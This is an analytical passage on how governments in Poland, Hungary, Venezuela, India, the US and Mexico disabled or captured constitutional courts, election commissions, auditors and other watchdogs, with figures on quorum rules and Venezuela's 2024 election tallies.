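### How few judges could block a ruling

Judges can block a case by staying away if their absence leaves the court without a quorum. On a court of N judges with a quorum of q, this takes N − q + 1 absentees. If rulings require a two-thirds majority, judges can also block one by voting against it. When n judges sit, a ruling needs two thirds of n votes, rounded up, so anyone who can keep the majority below that number can block the ruling. With all 15 seats filled, the December law changed the figures as follows.

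| | Old rules | December 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Absentees needed to prevent a full-bench sitting | 7 | 3 |
| Votes needed to block a ruling when 15 judges sit | 8 | 6 |
| Votes needed to block a ruling when 13 judges sit | 7 | 5 |

If Rzepliński had admitted all five December judges, they would have lost a vote of the whole Tribunal by ten to five, exactly the two-thirds majority needed for a ruling. But any three of them could have stopped the hearing by staying away. In April 2016 the Sejm filled another vacant seat. This would have brought the group to six, including the three disputed judges, enough to block every ruling with their votes alone.

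The Tribunal had only twelve working judges, one short of the quorum of 13, so no one had to block anything. It could reach 13 only if Duda swore in the October judges, which he refused to do, or if Rzepliński admitted the disputed December judges against the Tribunal's own rulings. The quorum therefore also put pressure on Rzepliński to admit the December judges.

The two-thirds rule had a side effect that the Venice Commission called incoherent. Complaints from individuals still went to a bench of seven judges, which decided by simple majority. If MPs challenged a law and nine of the 15 judges found it unconstitutional, the law would survive, but four judges out of seven could then annul it after a complaint from one citizen.

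The rule on order of arrival mattered most for new laws. The Tribunal took 21 months on average to reach judgment, and a challenge to any law passed in 2016 would go to the back of the queue. One slow case could also delay every case behind it. In July 2015 the Tribunal had referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, and on a strict reading of the rule it could not decide any later case until that court answered.

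The government presented all this as a way of giving citizens a fair hearing within a reasonable time. The Tribunal's statistics give little support to that claim, since only four cases from 2012 and 2013 were still pending. A mandatory six-month wait also works against that aim. The government cited foreign precedents too, but Luxembourg's court, which hears cases in order, may give priority to some of them, and Germany reserves its two-thirds votes for matters such as banning a party. The closest parallel is the Czech court, which needs nine votes from at most 15 judges to annul a statute, though it can sit with ten. Poland's constitution, however, says that the Tribunal rules by "a majority of votes", which the Tribunal and Polish constitutional lawyers had long taken to mean a simple majority.

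### Judging a law that stops the court from sitting

The act came into force on 28 December, the day the government published it, which left no time to review it beforehand. Twelve judges could not form the bench of 13 that it required, so they could not rule on the act while obeying it. If they set it aside, the government could say that their decision was not a ruling.

On 14 January the Tribunal decided to judge the act by the constitution alone. Under the constitution, the Tribunal's judges are subject only to the constitution, while ordinary judges are also subject to statutes. Pszczółkowski and Przyłębska, who had joined the bench two days earlier, dissented because they thought the act was in force and the Tribunal had to follow it. The best textual support for their view is the clause that leaves the Tribunal's procedure to statute.

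To defend the majority's approach, the Venice Commission imagined a one-line statute that abolishes constitutional review with immediate effect. If a court had to apply such a statute before examining it, a simple majority in parliament could immediately remove the constitution's protection. The argument is strong where obeying a rule would make review impossible. It doesn't justify ignoring every inconvenient rule, because a court that could ignore any procedure it disliked would in effect be writing its own.

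The thirteen-judge quorum falls on the right side of that line. The Tribunal could have reached thirteen by admitting the three disputed judges, but that would have meant disregarding its own rulings, and the six-month wait and the queue would still have applied. The government was also relying on a shortage of judges that Duda could have quickly ended.

The government sent nobody to the hearing on 8 March 2016. The day before, the deputy justice minister, Patryk Jaki, had said the judges were free people who could meet and order espresso and cookies if they liked. On 9 March the twelve judges struck down the whole act for its contents and for the way the Sejm had rushed it through.

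### Refusing to publish

A Polish law that the Tribunal strikes down loses its force when the ruling appears in the Journal of Laws. The constitution requires immediate publication, but the prime minister's office runs the journal. In December 2015 the office's head, Beata Kempa, had already held back the first ruling on the Tribunal's seats for almost two weeks because five judges had given it instead of a full bench. Three judges had withdrawn, leaving only eight available, one short of a full bench.

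Prime Minister Beata Szydło went further, saying even before the Tribunal's judgment of 9 March that she would not be able to publish it. Her office later told the Venice Commission that it checked only whether the Tribunal had followed the right procedure, and that this ruling lacked the 13 signatures the December law required. The commission's *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal* (2016) reports that the office could not name a legal basis for this check. The argument was also circular, because the missing signatures were a defect only under the law that the Tribunal had just annulled.

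No one could force the prime minister to publish the judges' decision. That March, Warsaw prosecutors received 100 reports that the failure to publish might be a crime, but in April they refused to open a case. Earlier in March the government had merged the offices of prosecutor general and justice minister, which put prosecutors under Zbigniew Ziobro, who had publicly denied that the decision was a ruling.

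The Tribunal went back to work under the old rules and decided 21 more cases by the summer, none of which the government published at the time. Other courts then had to choose whether to follow the Tribunal or the government. In late April the judges of the Supreme Court resolved that unpublished rulings were binding, and on 8 August the Supreme Administrative Court applied one. But the European Commission, in its *Reasoned Proposal in Accordance with Article 7(1)* (2017), wrote that the March ruling had no legal effect because it was unpublished. Citizens could not know whether an annulled law still applied unless they knew which office or court would handle the matter.

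Other countries leave less room for this. In Germany and Austria, a constitutional court's decision binds the parties once the court has delivered it, whether or not the official gazette publishes it. In Belgium, an annulment does depend on publication, but publication is automatic and the court controls it. Poland was vulnerable because one politician's office controlled publication, which everyone had regarded as a clerical step. Donald Tusk's government has since withheld publication of rulings by the Tribunal it inherited, as Szczerbiak describes.

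### A second law, and the same deadlock

In July 2016 the Sejm replaced the Tribunal's whole statute with one that met some of the critics' objections. The new act restored the simple majority, cut the wait before a hearing to 30 days and reduced the quorum to eleven. The Venice Commission thought this quorum workable as long as judges did their duty to attend. But the bench had twelve judges, so two absences were enough to prevent a full sitting, and that Sejm had by then elected three of the twelve.

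The act also created new ways to delay rulings. Four judges who disagreed with a proposed ruling could postpone it by three months, and then by three more. A full-bench hearing could not go ahead without the prosecutor general or a deputy, so Ziobro could stop one by sending nobody. Most challenges from MPs and other public bodies would be suspended for six months while the applicants refiled them. Another article ordered Rzepliński to assign cases to the three disputed judges, which would have given the current Sejm's appointees six of the 15 seats, more than the four needed to postpone a ruling.

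This time the Tribunal had two weeks before the act took effect, so it could rule without first setting the new rules aside. On 11 August it struck down all these devices. The government did not publish that ruling either. On 16 August it published the 21 rulings from the spring and summer, under an article that described them as issued in breach of the law, but left out the two that annulled its own statutes on the Tribunal. Two days later prosecutors announced criminal proceedings over Rzepliński's refusal to admit the three judges. According to the European Commission (2017), another 16 rulings went unpublished that autumn.

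### December 2016: from disabled to captured

Rzepliński's term ended that December. He had used his power over case assignments to keep the three disputed judges from hearing cases, so the choice of his successor would affect more than one of the court's fifteen votes.

The constitution lets Poland's president choose the Tribunal's president from candidates whom its judges propose. The July act had raised the number of candidates from two to three and given each judge a single vote. Under that system, as the Venice Commission had warned, three judges out of twelve could get their favourite onto the list. To keep that candidate off, three rivals would each need at least four votes, or twelve in all, and only nine votes remained. Poland's president could then appoint someone whom three quarters of the judges opposed.

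Parliament replaced these rules again before the vacancy arose, with three new laws that also provided for an acting president. *European Commission gives Poland two more months to solve constitutional court crisis* (bne IntelliNews, 2016) reports that Law and Justice rejected the Tribunal's own nominees and installed Przyłębska as acting head. The European Commission wanted the Tribunal's vice-president to stand in until a lawful appointment. According to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, Duda made Przyłębska the permanent president on 21 December, at about the time the Commission was discussing that request.

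Przyłębska let the three disputed judges take up their duties, but the judges elected by the current Sejm still lacked a majority. Rzepliński's departure had left 11 working judges, three of them elected by the current Sejm. The disputed judges raised that to six out of 14, and filling Rzepliński's seat made it seven out of 15, one short of a majority. But Przyłębska now assigned the cases, so she could do without the eighth vote.

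Once the government had captured the Tribunal, it no longer needed to obstruct it. A government that expects to win its cases has no reason to want a high quorum, a long queue of cases or rulings left out of the Journal of Laws. Disabling the Tribunal had protected the government from its review during the year before the capture, when the Sejm passed new laws on public broadcasting, the civil service, the police and the prosecution service.

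### Hungary's route: changing what the court may judge

Fidesz did not need to dispute whether the Hungarian court's rulings were valid, because it could change the constitution that the court was applying.

The first occasion was the 98% tax on severance payments, which the court annulled in October 2010. Within weeks parliament passed the tax again and amended the constitution to remove budget and tax laws largely from the court's jurisdiction, a tactic known as jurisdiction stripping. The court could still annul such laws, but only for breaching a short list of rights, among them life and human dignity, the protection of personal data and freedom of religion. The list left out property and equal treatment, the usual grounds for challenging a tax. In May 2011 the judges used the human dignity ground to annul the most retroactive part of the new tax. The constitution of 2012 kept the restriction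 for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income, and Hungary's debt was well above that.

In March 2013 parliament amended the constitution to get around rulings the court had already made. Over the previous few months, the court had struck down laws that punished rough sleeping, restricted campaign advertising and let parliament decide which religious communities counted as churches. The amendment added provisions on all three subjects to the constitution. A court cannot easily strike down part of a constitution, and the amendment barred this one from trying by limiting it to checking whether parliament had followed the right procedure for amendments.

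The same amendment declared that the court's rulings from before 2012 were no longer in force. Those rulings contained two decades of reasoning about what free speech or equality required, and the judges had said in 2012 that they would keep using it where the old and new constitutional texts matched. They later decided that they could still borrow the old arguments if they justified each one afresh. This reduced the amendment's effect, but litigants could no longer rely on a precedent simply because it existed. The amendment came a month before judges chosen by the governing parties became a majority of the court.

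Hungary's method was much harder to resist. In Poland, some judges read officially unpublished rulings on the Tribunal's website and applied them. In Hungary, a judge who wanted to follow the constitutional court's ruling on rough sleeping would have had to go against the constitution, which now contained the opposite rule and which every judge had sworn to uphold.

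## Taking over election commissions, auditors and other watchdogs

Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to get around the country's constitutional court. It only had to cut funding and change a statute to disable the Fiscal Council, a small body that checked the government's budget figures. Many watchdogs are just as vulnerable because they work differently from courts.

Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, but auditors can choose whom to examine, and election commissions have to act at every election whether or not anyone complains. A government that captures an auditor or election commission can protect itself from scrutiny and also use audits or candidate rules against its opponents.

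Watchdogs also need more resources than judges do. Judges can decide a case from the papers and arguments the parties submit. Auditors need accounts from the ministries they audit, and budget analysts need official data and a staff of economists. Venezuela's election council selected more than 900,000 citizens to run the polls for the 2021 regional elections, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Venezuela 2021 Final Report*. Watchdogs' funding usually comes from a budget that the parliamentary majority votes on every year. Kopits (2011) reports in *Independent Fiscal Institutions* that budget watchdogs in Canada and Sweden faced cuts or threats of cuts after critical assessments, and that Canada's government also withheld data.

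Few watchdogs can order a government to do anything, but an election commission can declare who has won an election. A government therefore has more reason to capture a commission than to deprive it of funds.

### How Venezuela's judges came to choose the election council

On paper, Venezuela's National Electoral Council has most of the usual protections. The constitution reserves its five seats for people without party ties. Civil society nominates three members, university faculties of law and politics nominate one, and the branch of state that includes the comptroller nominates one. Members serve seven years. The National Assembly elects three at the start of its term and two halfway through, and each needs the votes of two thirds of the assembly.

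The article on the council does not say what happens if no candidate gets two thirds. Another article lets the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Tribunal declare that a legislature has unconstitutionally failed to act, then set a deadline and, if necessary, guidelines for correcting the failure. The text doesn't say that judges may do the legislature's job themselves, but Crónica Uno's *Omisión legislativa* counts at least four occasions before 2020 on which the Tribunal chose election officials because the legislature had failed to act.

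In 2014 the ruling party had a majority in Venezuela's National Assembly but not two thirds. The Carter Center's *Occasional Report on Venezuela's Political Electoral Context* (2014) records that after the terms of three electoral council members ran out, the Assembly took another year and a half to complete the committee that screens candidates. That December the Assembly's president asked the Supreme Tribunal to step in. The Tribunal ruled that the Assembly had failed to act and named Tibisay Lucena, Sandra Oblitas and Luis Emilio Rondón, according to El Venezolano Houston's *Tribunal Supremo designó a Lucena, Oblitas y Rondón como rectores del CNE*. Lucena and Oblitas already sat on the council, and Rondón was close to the opposition. María Corina Machado, an opposition politician, urged the opposition's nominees to refuse their posts. Venezuela Blog's *More Continuity than Change in New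 CNE* reports that one alternate member, Pablo Durán, refused his.

The Tribunal had some justification in 2014, since the country needed a council and the Assembly was badly late. But if judges friendly to the governing party get to choose when there is a deadlock, that party has little reason to negotiate with its opponents.

The next case is harder to defend. The opposition won two thirds of the Assembly in December 2015, enough to choose council members without other parties' votes. The Tribunal then barred it from seating several legislators. When the Assembly swore them in anyway, the Tribunal held it in contempt and declared all its acts void while the contempt lasted. In August 2016 the Assembly set up a committee to screen candidates for two council seats that would fall vacant on 4 December. The Tribunal Supremo de Justicia's *Sentencia 1086* (2016) ruled the committee void because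 of the contempt, then held that the Assembly had failed to fill the seats.

The judges treated the case as a pure question of law, which let them skip the usual proceedings. They ruled on 13 December, eleven days after a ruling-party politician, Héctor Rodríguez, filed the request. They reappointed both outgoing members, Socorro Hernández and Tania D'Amelio, until 2023. The disputed legislators had asked to leave the Assembly a month earlier, but the judges said the Assembly had not yet formally removed them.

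In 2020 the Tribunal filled all five seats. On 5 June it declared another omission, set aside parts of the election law and told the council to write the replacement rules itself, according to Diario La Región's *Nuevamente el Poder Judicial asume la designación del Consejo Nacional Electoral* (2020). Five days later the Tribunal gave the Assembly's nominations committee 72 hours to submit names. The committee replied that it had no list, and the Tribunal appointed a council on 12 June, before its own deadline.

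Diario de Los Andes reported that the council's new president was Indira Alfonzo, until then a justice and the Tribunal's first vice-president. Gladys Gutiérrez, who had signed the 2014 ruling as president of the Tribunal, got another seat, and D'Amelio kept hers. The Venezuelan constitutional lawyer Brewer Carías (2020), in *El Circo Electoral*, calls the June ruling void. He objects that it followed a one-day "trial" without parties, and that its text only became known more than ten days later, by which time the Tribunal had already filled the council.

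The main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election that this council ran in December 2020, and the government regained control of the Assembly. In May 2021, after talks with the opposition and civil society, the new Assembly appointed another council, with three members close to the government and two who were not. Many people told the EU Election Observation Mission that the new council was the most balanced in twenty years. It carried out 16 audits of the 2021 regional elections, and its two independent-minded members dissented openly when the council disqualified candidates.

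This council lasted about two years. In 2023 its government-aligned members resigned with five years of their terms left. The other two at first refused to go but then had to leave. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) reports that most interviewees thought the replacement council less independent than earlier ones. The new council's president, Elvis Amoroso, had been comptroller general.

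### The comptroller's bans

Venezuela's comptroller can by statute bar people from standing for election as an administrative penalty, without a trial. The constitution, however, allows only a final court judgment to suspend political rights. The government can point to the statute and argue that officials who misuse public money should not run again, but this argument is weaker because the comptroller does not publish the evidence and an appeal does not put the ban on hold.

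The comptroller barred 27 candidates in the 2021 regional elections. Fifteen came from the Communist Party, which had left Maduro's coalition the year before, so the bans also punished former allies. In the state of Barinas the opposition's Freddy Superlano won the governorship, but the Tribunal stopped the election council from proclaiming him the winner, citing the comptroller's order disqualifying him. The comptroller had never published this order or sent it to Superlano, and the council had not received it either. The Tribunal set a new election for January 2022, which another opposition candidate won.

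In June 2023 Machado formally entered the opposition's primary for the presidential election. Days later the government announced that she could not run for office for fifteen years. It alleged that she had supported US sanctions and taken part in corruption, but would not show her the grounds for the decision. She won the primary that October with more than 90% of about 2.4 million votes. In January 2024 the Tribunal upheld her ban and, on the same day, a fifteen-year ban on Henrique Capriles, who had run for president twice.

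The opposition chose Corina Yoris, a university professor, to replace Machado. No one had barred her, but the council's online system would not accept her registration before the deadline, and the council never explained why. That left Edmundo González, a retired diplomat whom one opposition party had registered as a placeholder. The comptroller disqualified 19 more opposition politicians and officials between January and July 2024, including 12 serving mayors.

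### The election of 28 July 2024

The council helped Maduro in several ways before the vote. It held the election in July instead of at the end of the year, which left less time to register voters. It opened 1,762 new voting centres, most of them in ruling-party strongholds, according to the opposition and independent experts. It also required party agents, who watch the vote at each polling station, to be registered voters there, which made it hard for the opposition to find agents in ruling-party strongholds. Only about 69,000 of the estimated 5.5 million voting-age Venezuelans abroad could vote. In May the council withdrew its invitation to EU observers.

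The opposition nevertheless trusted the voting machines, and the Carter Center thinks it was right to. Each machine records a vote and prints a paper receipt, which the voter checks and puts in a box. When the polls close, the machine prints a results sheet, called an *acta*, which poll workers and party agents sign on the screen. The machine sends the figures to tallying centres in Caracas and prints more copies of the sheet for the party agents. At about half the machines, officials then open the box and count the receipts in public. These steps make it hard to falsify the vote at a polling station without leaving evidence, but only three council officials can see the national totals on election night.

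Shortly after midnight, Amoroso announced that Maduro had won with 51.2% of the vote and that the result was irreversible. The council's later figures show that Maduro was then ahead by about 700,000 votes, with about 2.3 million still uncounted. The council published no results for individual polling stations. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the Colombian observer group MOE, summarises the second bulletin, which the council issued on 2 August. Meanwhile, the opposition posted photographs of its agents' results sheets online.

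| | Council, 29 July | Council, 2 August | Opposition's results sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling stations covered | 80% | 96.87% | 81.7% (24,532 of 30,026) |
| Maduro | 5,150,092 (51.2%) | 6,408,844 (51.9%) | 3,241,461 (30.4%) |
| González | 4,445,978 (44.2%) | About 5.3 million (43.1%) | 7,156,462 (67.1%) |
| Results by polling station | None | None | Published, with photographs |

If the opposition's sheets are genuine, the official result is impossible. González led by 3,915,001 votes at the polling stations those sheets cover. The remaining stations had 3,576,544 registered voters, so even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2% to 47.8%. The winner would therefore be the same even if the opposition was better at collecting sheets in places where it was popular. González's official total is also about 1.8 million votes lower than his total on the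 published sheets alone.

The government said the opposition had forged the sheets. The Carter Center checked 100 randomly chosen polling stations and found the opposition had copied the figures correctly. It also examined several original sheets, which were on the council's security paper and carried the signatures and digital codes that the machines print. To forge the sheets, the opposition would have had to produce more than 24,000 of them and photograph them on many different phones within days. The council and the ruling party could have exposed a forgery by publishing their own copies, but neither did.

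Amoroso blamed a cyberattack for the delays and the missing data. But the council had described its transmission network as cut off from the internet, and Amoroso himself had announced that 80% of the results had arrived. The council later said the attack had hit its website, which would not have stopped it from giving the parties the results on a memory stick. It also cancelled the three audits due after the election, including a telecommunications audit that could have found traces of an attack.

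On 31 July Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal to verify the result, although the constitution gives that task to the council. The council handed the judges electoral material that it had refused to publish. Videos on social media showed masked staff looking through what appeared to be results sheets. The Tribunal did not publish its method or let opposition agents or independent observers attend. It confirmed Maduro's victory on 22 August. Two other presidential candidates asked it to annul that ruling, but it replied that the matter was settled. González left for Spain in September after learning that he might be arrested.

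The government captured the council but not the whole election system. Most polling staff whom observers watched did their jobs properly, and the machines seem to have counted correctly. The government needed only the few people at the top who announced the result and a court that would confirm it. It could not control the paper copies that the law let its opponents take home. Outsiders know who won because of those copies, although they did not change who held office.

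Venezuela kept its electoral council after Maduro's fall in January 2026. La Verdad's *Oenegés instan a renovar el CNE antes de diciembre* (2026) reports that government allies still controlled the council in August, when fourteen civic groups called for its replacement by December. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reports that on 29 October the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, promised that a "revamped" authority would run future elections. The EUAA reports that the comptroller's office was also unchanged when a UN fact-finding mission reviewed it in March.

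### India's selection panel

India's dispute is over who sits on the panel that picks election commissioners. For decades the president appointed them on the government's advice, because parliament had never passed the law on appointments that the constitution envisaged. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose them until parliament legislated. That December parliament passed a law that kept the panel but replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister selects, so the government has two of the three votes.

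The government argued that the Court had only meant its panel to fill a gap, and that parliament was entitled to design a permanent one. It was right about this, since the Court had said that its arrangement would last until parliament acted. The government also argued that a commission can be independent without a judge on its selection panel. The law also gives the opposition a seat on the panel, which it never had before 2023.

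But the opposition's member has little influence if the other two members always vote together. In March 2024 the opposition's representative, Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, dissented from the choice of two commissioners and complained that he had seen the shortlist only minutes before the meeting. That month the Supreme Court declined to suspend the law.

The law concentrates the power to appoint in one actor more than the Court's panel did, but slightly less than the old practice did. It makes capture easier than the panel did, but showing that the government has captured the commission would take evidence of how the commissioners behave.

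### Hungary's auditors and chief prosecutor

In 2010 Hungary's parliament elected László Domokos, a sitting Fidesz member of parliament, to head the State Audit Office for twelve years. The office audits political parties as well as ministries. According to *The Hungarian State Audit Office's assault on democracy* (2018), a critical account published by Hungarian Free Press, Domokos had been a deputy leader of the party's parliamentary group from 1998 to 2002. Because the office has one head, filling a single vacancy was enough to capture it, whereas the constitutional court had to be packed.

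In the best-known case, shortly before the April 2018 election, the office found that Jobbik, then second in the polls, had rented billboards below the market price, and treated the discount as an illegal donation. It ordered the party to pay 331 million forints within 15 days, and Jobbik stood to lose the same amount again. International observers put the total at 663 million forints, as International IDEA's *Which institution(s) is responsible for examining financial reports and/or investigating violations?* records. Other opposition parties also had to pay. Jobbik could not contest the finding in court because Hungarian law does not allow parties to challenge the office's findings there.

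Critics said the office had not investigated Fidesz or its Christian Democrat ally in this way, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Opposition sees ÁSz fines as politically motivated*. When the opposition parties Jobbik and Democratic Coalition renewed the accusation in 2019, the office denied acting on political orders and called Democratic Coalition's complaint an attack on the rule of law, as XpatLoop's *Hungarian Opposition Parties Decry Audit Office Fines* (2019) reports.

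After the 2022 election the State Audit Office of Hungary, by then under László Windisch, found that the opposition alliance had illegally received more than 261 million forints from abroad through the movement Everybody's Hungary. The Budapest Times' *Audit Office finds opposition parties received illegal campaign financing* reports that the office ordered the parties to pay the whole sum to the state. In its *Audit of the accounting of funds spent in the 2022 parliamentary election*, the office replied to complaints of bias that it had examined everyone who won at least 1% of the vote.

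The State Audit Office of Hungary also audited the ruling parties, at least in later years, so the claim that it looked only at the opposition is wrong for that period. Its *Summary of the Audit Reports on Four parties and party foundations* covers Fidesz and the Christian Democrats for 2020 and 2021, along with two opposition parties. The office recommended corrections to all four and found serious weaknesses only at the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party.

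But auditing every party doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the auditor still decides what counts as a donation and which invoices to question. The money from abroad in 2022 was real, so not every penalty was a pretext. The evidence shows at most that the office made several costly decisions against the government's rivals, that a former colleague of the government led it during some of them, and that no court could check them.

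Péter Polt's position as chief prosecutor was useful to the government in a less visible way. He had run for parliament as a Fidesz candidate in the 1990s and was chief prosecutor from 2000 to 2006. Parliament elected him again in 2010 and re-elected him in 2019 for nine years. Electing a chief prosecutor requires a two-thirds vote and, as with the constitutional judges, the incumbent stays on if parliament cannot agree on a successor.

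In 2018, while Polt was in office, the EU's anti-fraud office reported serious irregularities in street-lighting contracts won by a company that Orbán's son-in-law had partly owned. Hungarian police closed their investigation that November without charging anyone. Cases like this are hard to assess from outside because without a prosecution there is no trial and little published evidence. Polt denied that politics influenced his work. In 2025 parliament elected him to the Constitutional Court and made him its president.

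### The Fiscal Council

Hungary set up its Fiscal Council in 2008, after years of large deficits and during an international bailout. The president, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated one of its three members, and parliament elected all three unanimously. Members served a single nine-year term, longer than two parliamentary terms, and could not have held political office in the previous four years. Public bodies had two weeks to answer the council's requests for data, including confidential data.

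The council's staff of economists forecast the budget and estimated what each new bill would cost. During the debate on the 2010 budget, they picked about 300 of some 1,400 proposed amendments, costed them in three days and found that most would break the rule against adding to the deficit. The council could not block anything, so it published its calculations and relied on voters and investors to react. Kopits, who chaired the council and so is not a neutral witness, describes some success with the Socialist government, which dropped a plan to stop regular reporting of state companies' losses after the council objected. Fidesz later revived the plan and passed it.

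In November 2010 the council called the medium-term forecasts in Fidesz's first full budget grossly optimistic, because they assumed too much growth from a new flat income tax. It also criticised the lack of clarity about pension assets the state was taking over. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of what it had asked for. The government followed with a bill to close the council's office, replace its members and reduce its remit, saying this would save money.

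The new council consisted of an unpaid, part-time chair, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office. Since Domokos ran the audit office, Fidesz's capture of that office also gave it an ally on the council. The council had no staff and could comment only on the annual budget. The 2012 constitution then barred parliament from passing a budget without the council's consent, but the council no longer had economists to advise it on when to withhold that consent.

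Long terms had protected the old council's members but not the council itself, which was established by an ordinary law. Kopits contrasts this with the government's attempt to remove Hungary's central bank governor, which failed because European treaty law protected the post.

### Dismissal and abolition

Inspectors general are auditors inside US federal departments who investigate waste and misconduct. The president may remove them, but since 2022 the law has required 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each dismissal. On the night of 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email. The emails cited changing priorities, and he gave Congress no notice.

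The Trump administration argued that the constitution lets a president remove executive branch officials and that Congress cannot add conditions. Ronald Reagan had set a precedent by dismissing all the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some. In September 2025 a federal judge found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The law protected inspectors only by delaying and publicizing their dismissal, and Trump avoided the delay by not giving notice.

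Mexico's transparency institute (INAI) could order public bodies to release documents they had refused to hand over. It had seven commissioners and needed five to hold a meeting. In 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador vetoed two of the Senate's appointments, and the Senate left the seats empty. From April the institute had only four commissioners and could not decide appeals until August, when the Supreme Court let it meet without the usual quorum.

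In late 2024 the ruling coalition, by then under President Claudia Sheinbaum, amended the constitution to abolish the institute and several other autonomous agencies. It said they were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries. The institute's work on access to information went largely to a new anti-corruption ministry, which answers to the president. Cost can be a good reason to merge agencies, but people who cannot get a document from the federal government must now appeal to another part of the same government.

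Venezuela had done something similar much earlier. Kopits reports that Chávez closed the legislature's budget office in 2000 after only three years of work.

### Which levers governments used, and who could see them

| Body | Main lever | What people could see at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela's election council | Friendly judges filled seats after a deadlock | The appointments, but in 2020 not the full ruling behind them |
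| Venezuela's comptroller | An existing power to ban candidates | Sometimes nothing until after the vote |
| India's Election Commission | A government majority on the selection panel | A public bill and debate |
| Hungary's State Audit Office | A party politician appointed to a vacancy | A routine election in parliament, and later the penalties |
| Hungary's chief prosecutor | A party ally with a long, renewable term | The appointment, but little about cases he did not bring |
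| Hungary's Fiscal Council | Loss of funds, staff and most of its remit | The cuts, which drew protests at home and abroad |
| US inspectors general | Dismissal without notice or detailed reasons | The dismissals, within hours |
| Mexico's transparency institute | Empty seats, then abolition | Months without meetings, then a constitutional amendment |

The governments tended to disable or abolish bodies that could only embarrass them, such as a fiscal council that publishes forecasts they dislike. They tended to capture bodies with powers they could use, such as an election council that declares winners or an auditor who can fine parties. The exception is Hungary's Fiscal Council, which Fidesz first disabled and then rebuilt with a power the government could use.

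The most visible measures were not the easiest to stop. Newspapers, economists and investors all objected when Hungary dismantled the Fiscal Council, but Fidesz had the votes to do it anyway. Publicity did let the people affected respond. The US inspectors could go to court because they knew at once that they had lost their jobs. Superlano, by contrast, learned of the order against him only after he had campaigned for governor of Barinas and won.

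## What captured courts are used for

A friendly constitutional court can get a government things it could not get by its own orders, because people obey judges for reasons that do not apply to politicians. Hungary, Poland and Venezuela all kept their courts after capturing them, although their governments had little left to fear from the courts and could have closed them.

A captured court can give a government's actions legal form. A president who runs again despite a term limit openly breaks the constitution. If judges first rule that the limit does not apply, critics have to argue about legal interpretation, which alarms fewer people. Landau and Dixon note that opposition legislators and civic groups often accept rulings they strongly dislike. Foreign governments also hesitate to criticize a court, partly because they have spent years promoting respect for judges abroad.

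Judges can take the blame for a measure that would lose politicians votes. Their rulings also bind other officials. An election official who doubts that a candidate is eligible, or a general who is unsure who is president, can't easily refuse to comply once the highest court has ruled.

The benefits shrink when the court is visibly dependent. In Senegal in 2012, five judges, all appointees of President Abdoulaye Wade, ruled that he could seek a third term. Opposition leaders called it a constitutional coup, and Wade lost the election. A captured court that sometimes rules against the government is therefore more useful than one that never does. Hungary's court has ruled against Fidesz in several major cases, though that doesn't show that Fidesz planned those rulings.

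### Weak and strong forms

Landau and Dixon use the term "abusive judicial review" for rulings in which judges intentionally damage the "democratic minimum core". They define this core as free and fair elections between competing parties, plus the political rights and independent institutions that such elections need.

In the weak form, judges let a harmful law or decision stand. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal did this for a decade. It upheld Chávez's decision to take an opposition television station off the air, as well as election rules that favoured him. After voters narrowly rejected his constitutional reforms in 2007, the government passed many of the same changes as statutes, and the Tribunal upheld those too. A study that Landau and Dixon cite found no ruling against the national government between 2005 and 2014.

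In the strong form, judges themselves remove a limit on power. In June 2017 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the law on the National Council of the Judiciary, which helps choose the country's judges, ruling that it treated different levels of court unequally. Law and Justice used this defect to justify a new law that gave politicians control of appointments to the council and ended the sitting members' terms early. Landau and Dixon consider the Tribunal's reasoning dubious, and the Polish legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski thinks it was a pretext.

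The strong form is most useful to a government that lacks the votes to amend the constitution, because judges can remove a clause without a vote in parliament by finding that it conflicts with some higher principle.

### How Venezuela's judges replaced the parliament

The Venezuelan Tribunal turned to the strong form after the opposition won the December 2015 election. It found the National Assembly in contempt in a dispute over three seats in remote areas, where its electoral chamber had upheld complaints of fraud. Those seats mattered because the opposition had 112 of the 167, exactly the number it needed for a two-thirds majority.

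Other rulings took away the Assembly's powers one at a time. In February 2016 the constitutional chamber ruled that Maduro's economic emergency decree stayed in force even though the Assembly had used its constitutional power to reject it. When the opposition proposed an amendment to shorten presidential terms, the chamber held that the amendment would be unconstitutional.

In April, Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal struck down an amnesty for the government's opponents, four days after receiving the case. The judges relied on Latin American human rights rulings that limit amnesties. Courts had developed those limits mainly to stop outgoing military governments from pardoning their torturers, but this law would have freed people the government had locked up. Venezuela had also left the regional human rights convention in 2013, as the Tribunal had urged.

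The budget ruling of late 2016 shows the method most clearly. The constitution requires the Assembly to approve a budget, but the judges had held the Assembly in contempt and did not recognise its votes, so in their view it could not pass one. They called this a "legislative omission", although their own refusal to recognise the votes had caused it, and let Maduro issue the budget himself and bring it to them for approval. They had used the same device to fill the election council.

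In March 2017 the judges extended the argument to everything the Assembly did. They ruled that the constitutional chamber would exercise the Assembly's powers itself, or choose another body to do so, as long as the contempt lasted.

The government could fairly say that a legislature must obey court orders and that this one had openly refused. But the order concerned three seats, and the penalty cancelled every legislator's vote and continued after the three members had asked to leave.

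Even Venezuela's attorney general, until then a loyalist, denounced the March ruling. Within days the judges withdrew the part that transferred the Assembly's powers, but they kept the finding of contempt, so the Assembly still could not pass laws. The Assembly appointed rival justices, and the International Commission of Jurists reports that the authorities persecuted them.

Landau and Dixon concede that this case fits their theory imperfectly. By 2017 few people at home or abroad believed the Tribunal was independent, yet its rulings still disabled the Assembly. Legal form seems to have mattered less than the power to bind officials, since the ministries and the army continued to act as though the Assembly had no powers.

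### An acting president without a deadline

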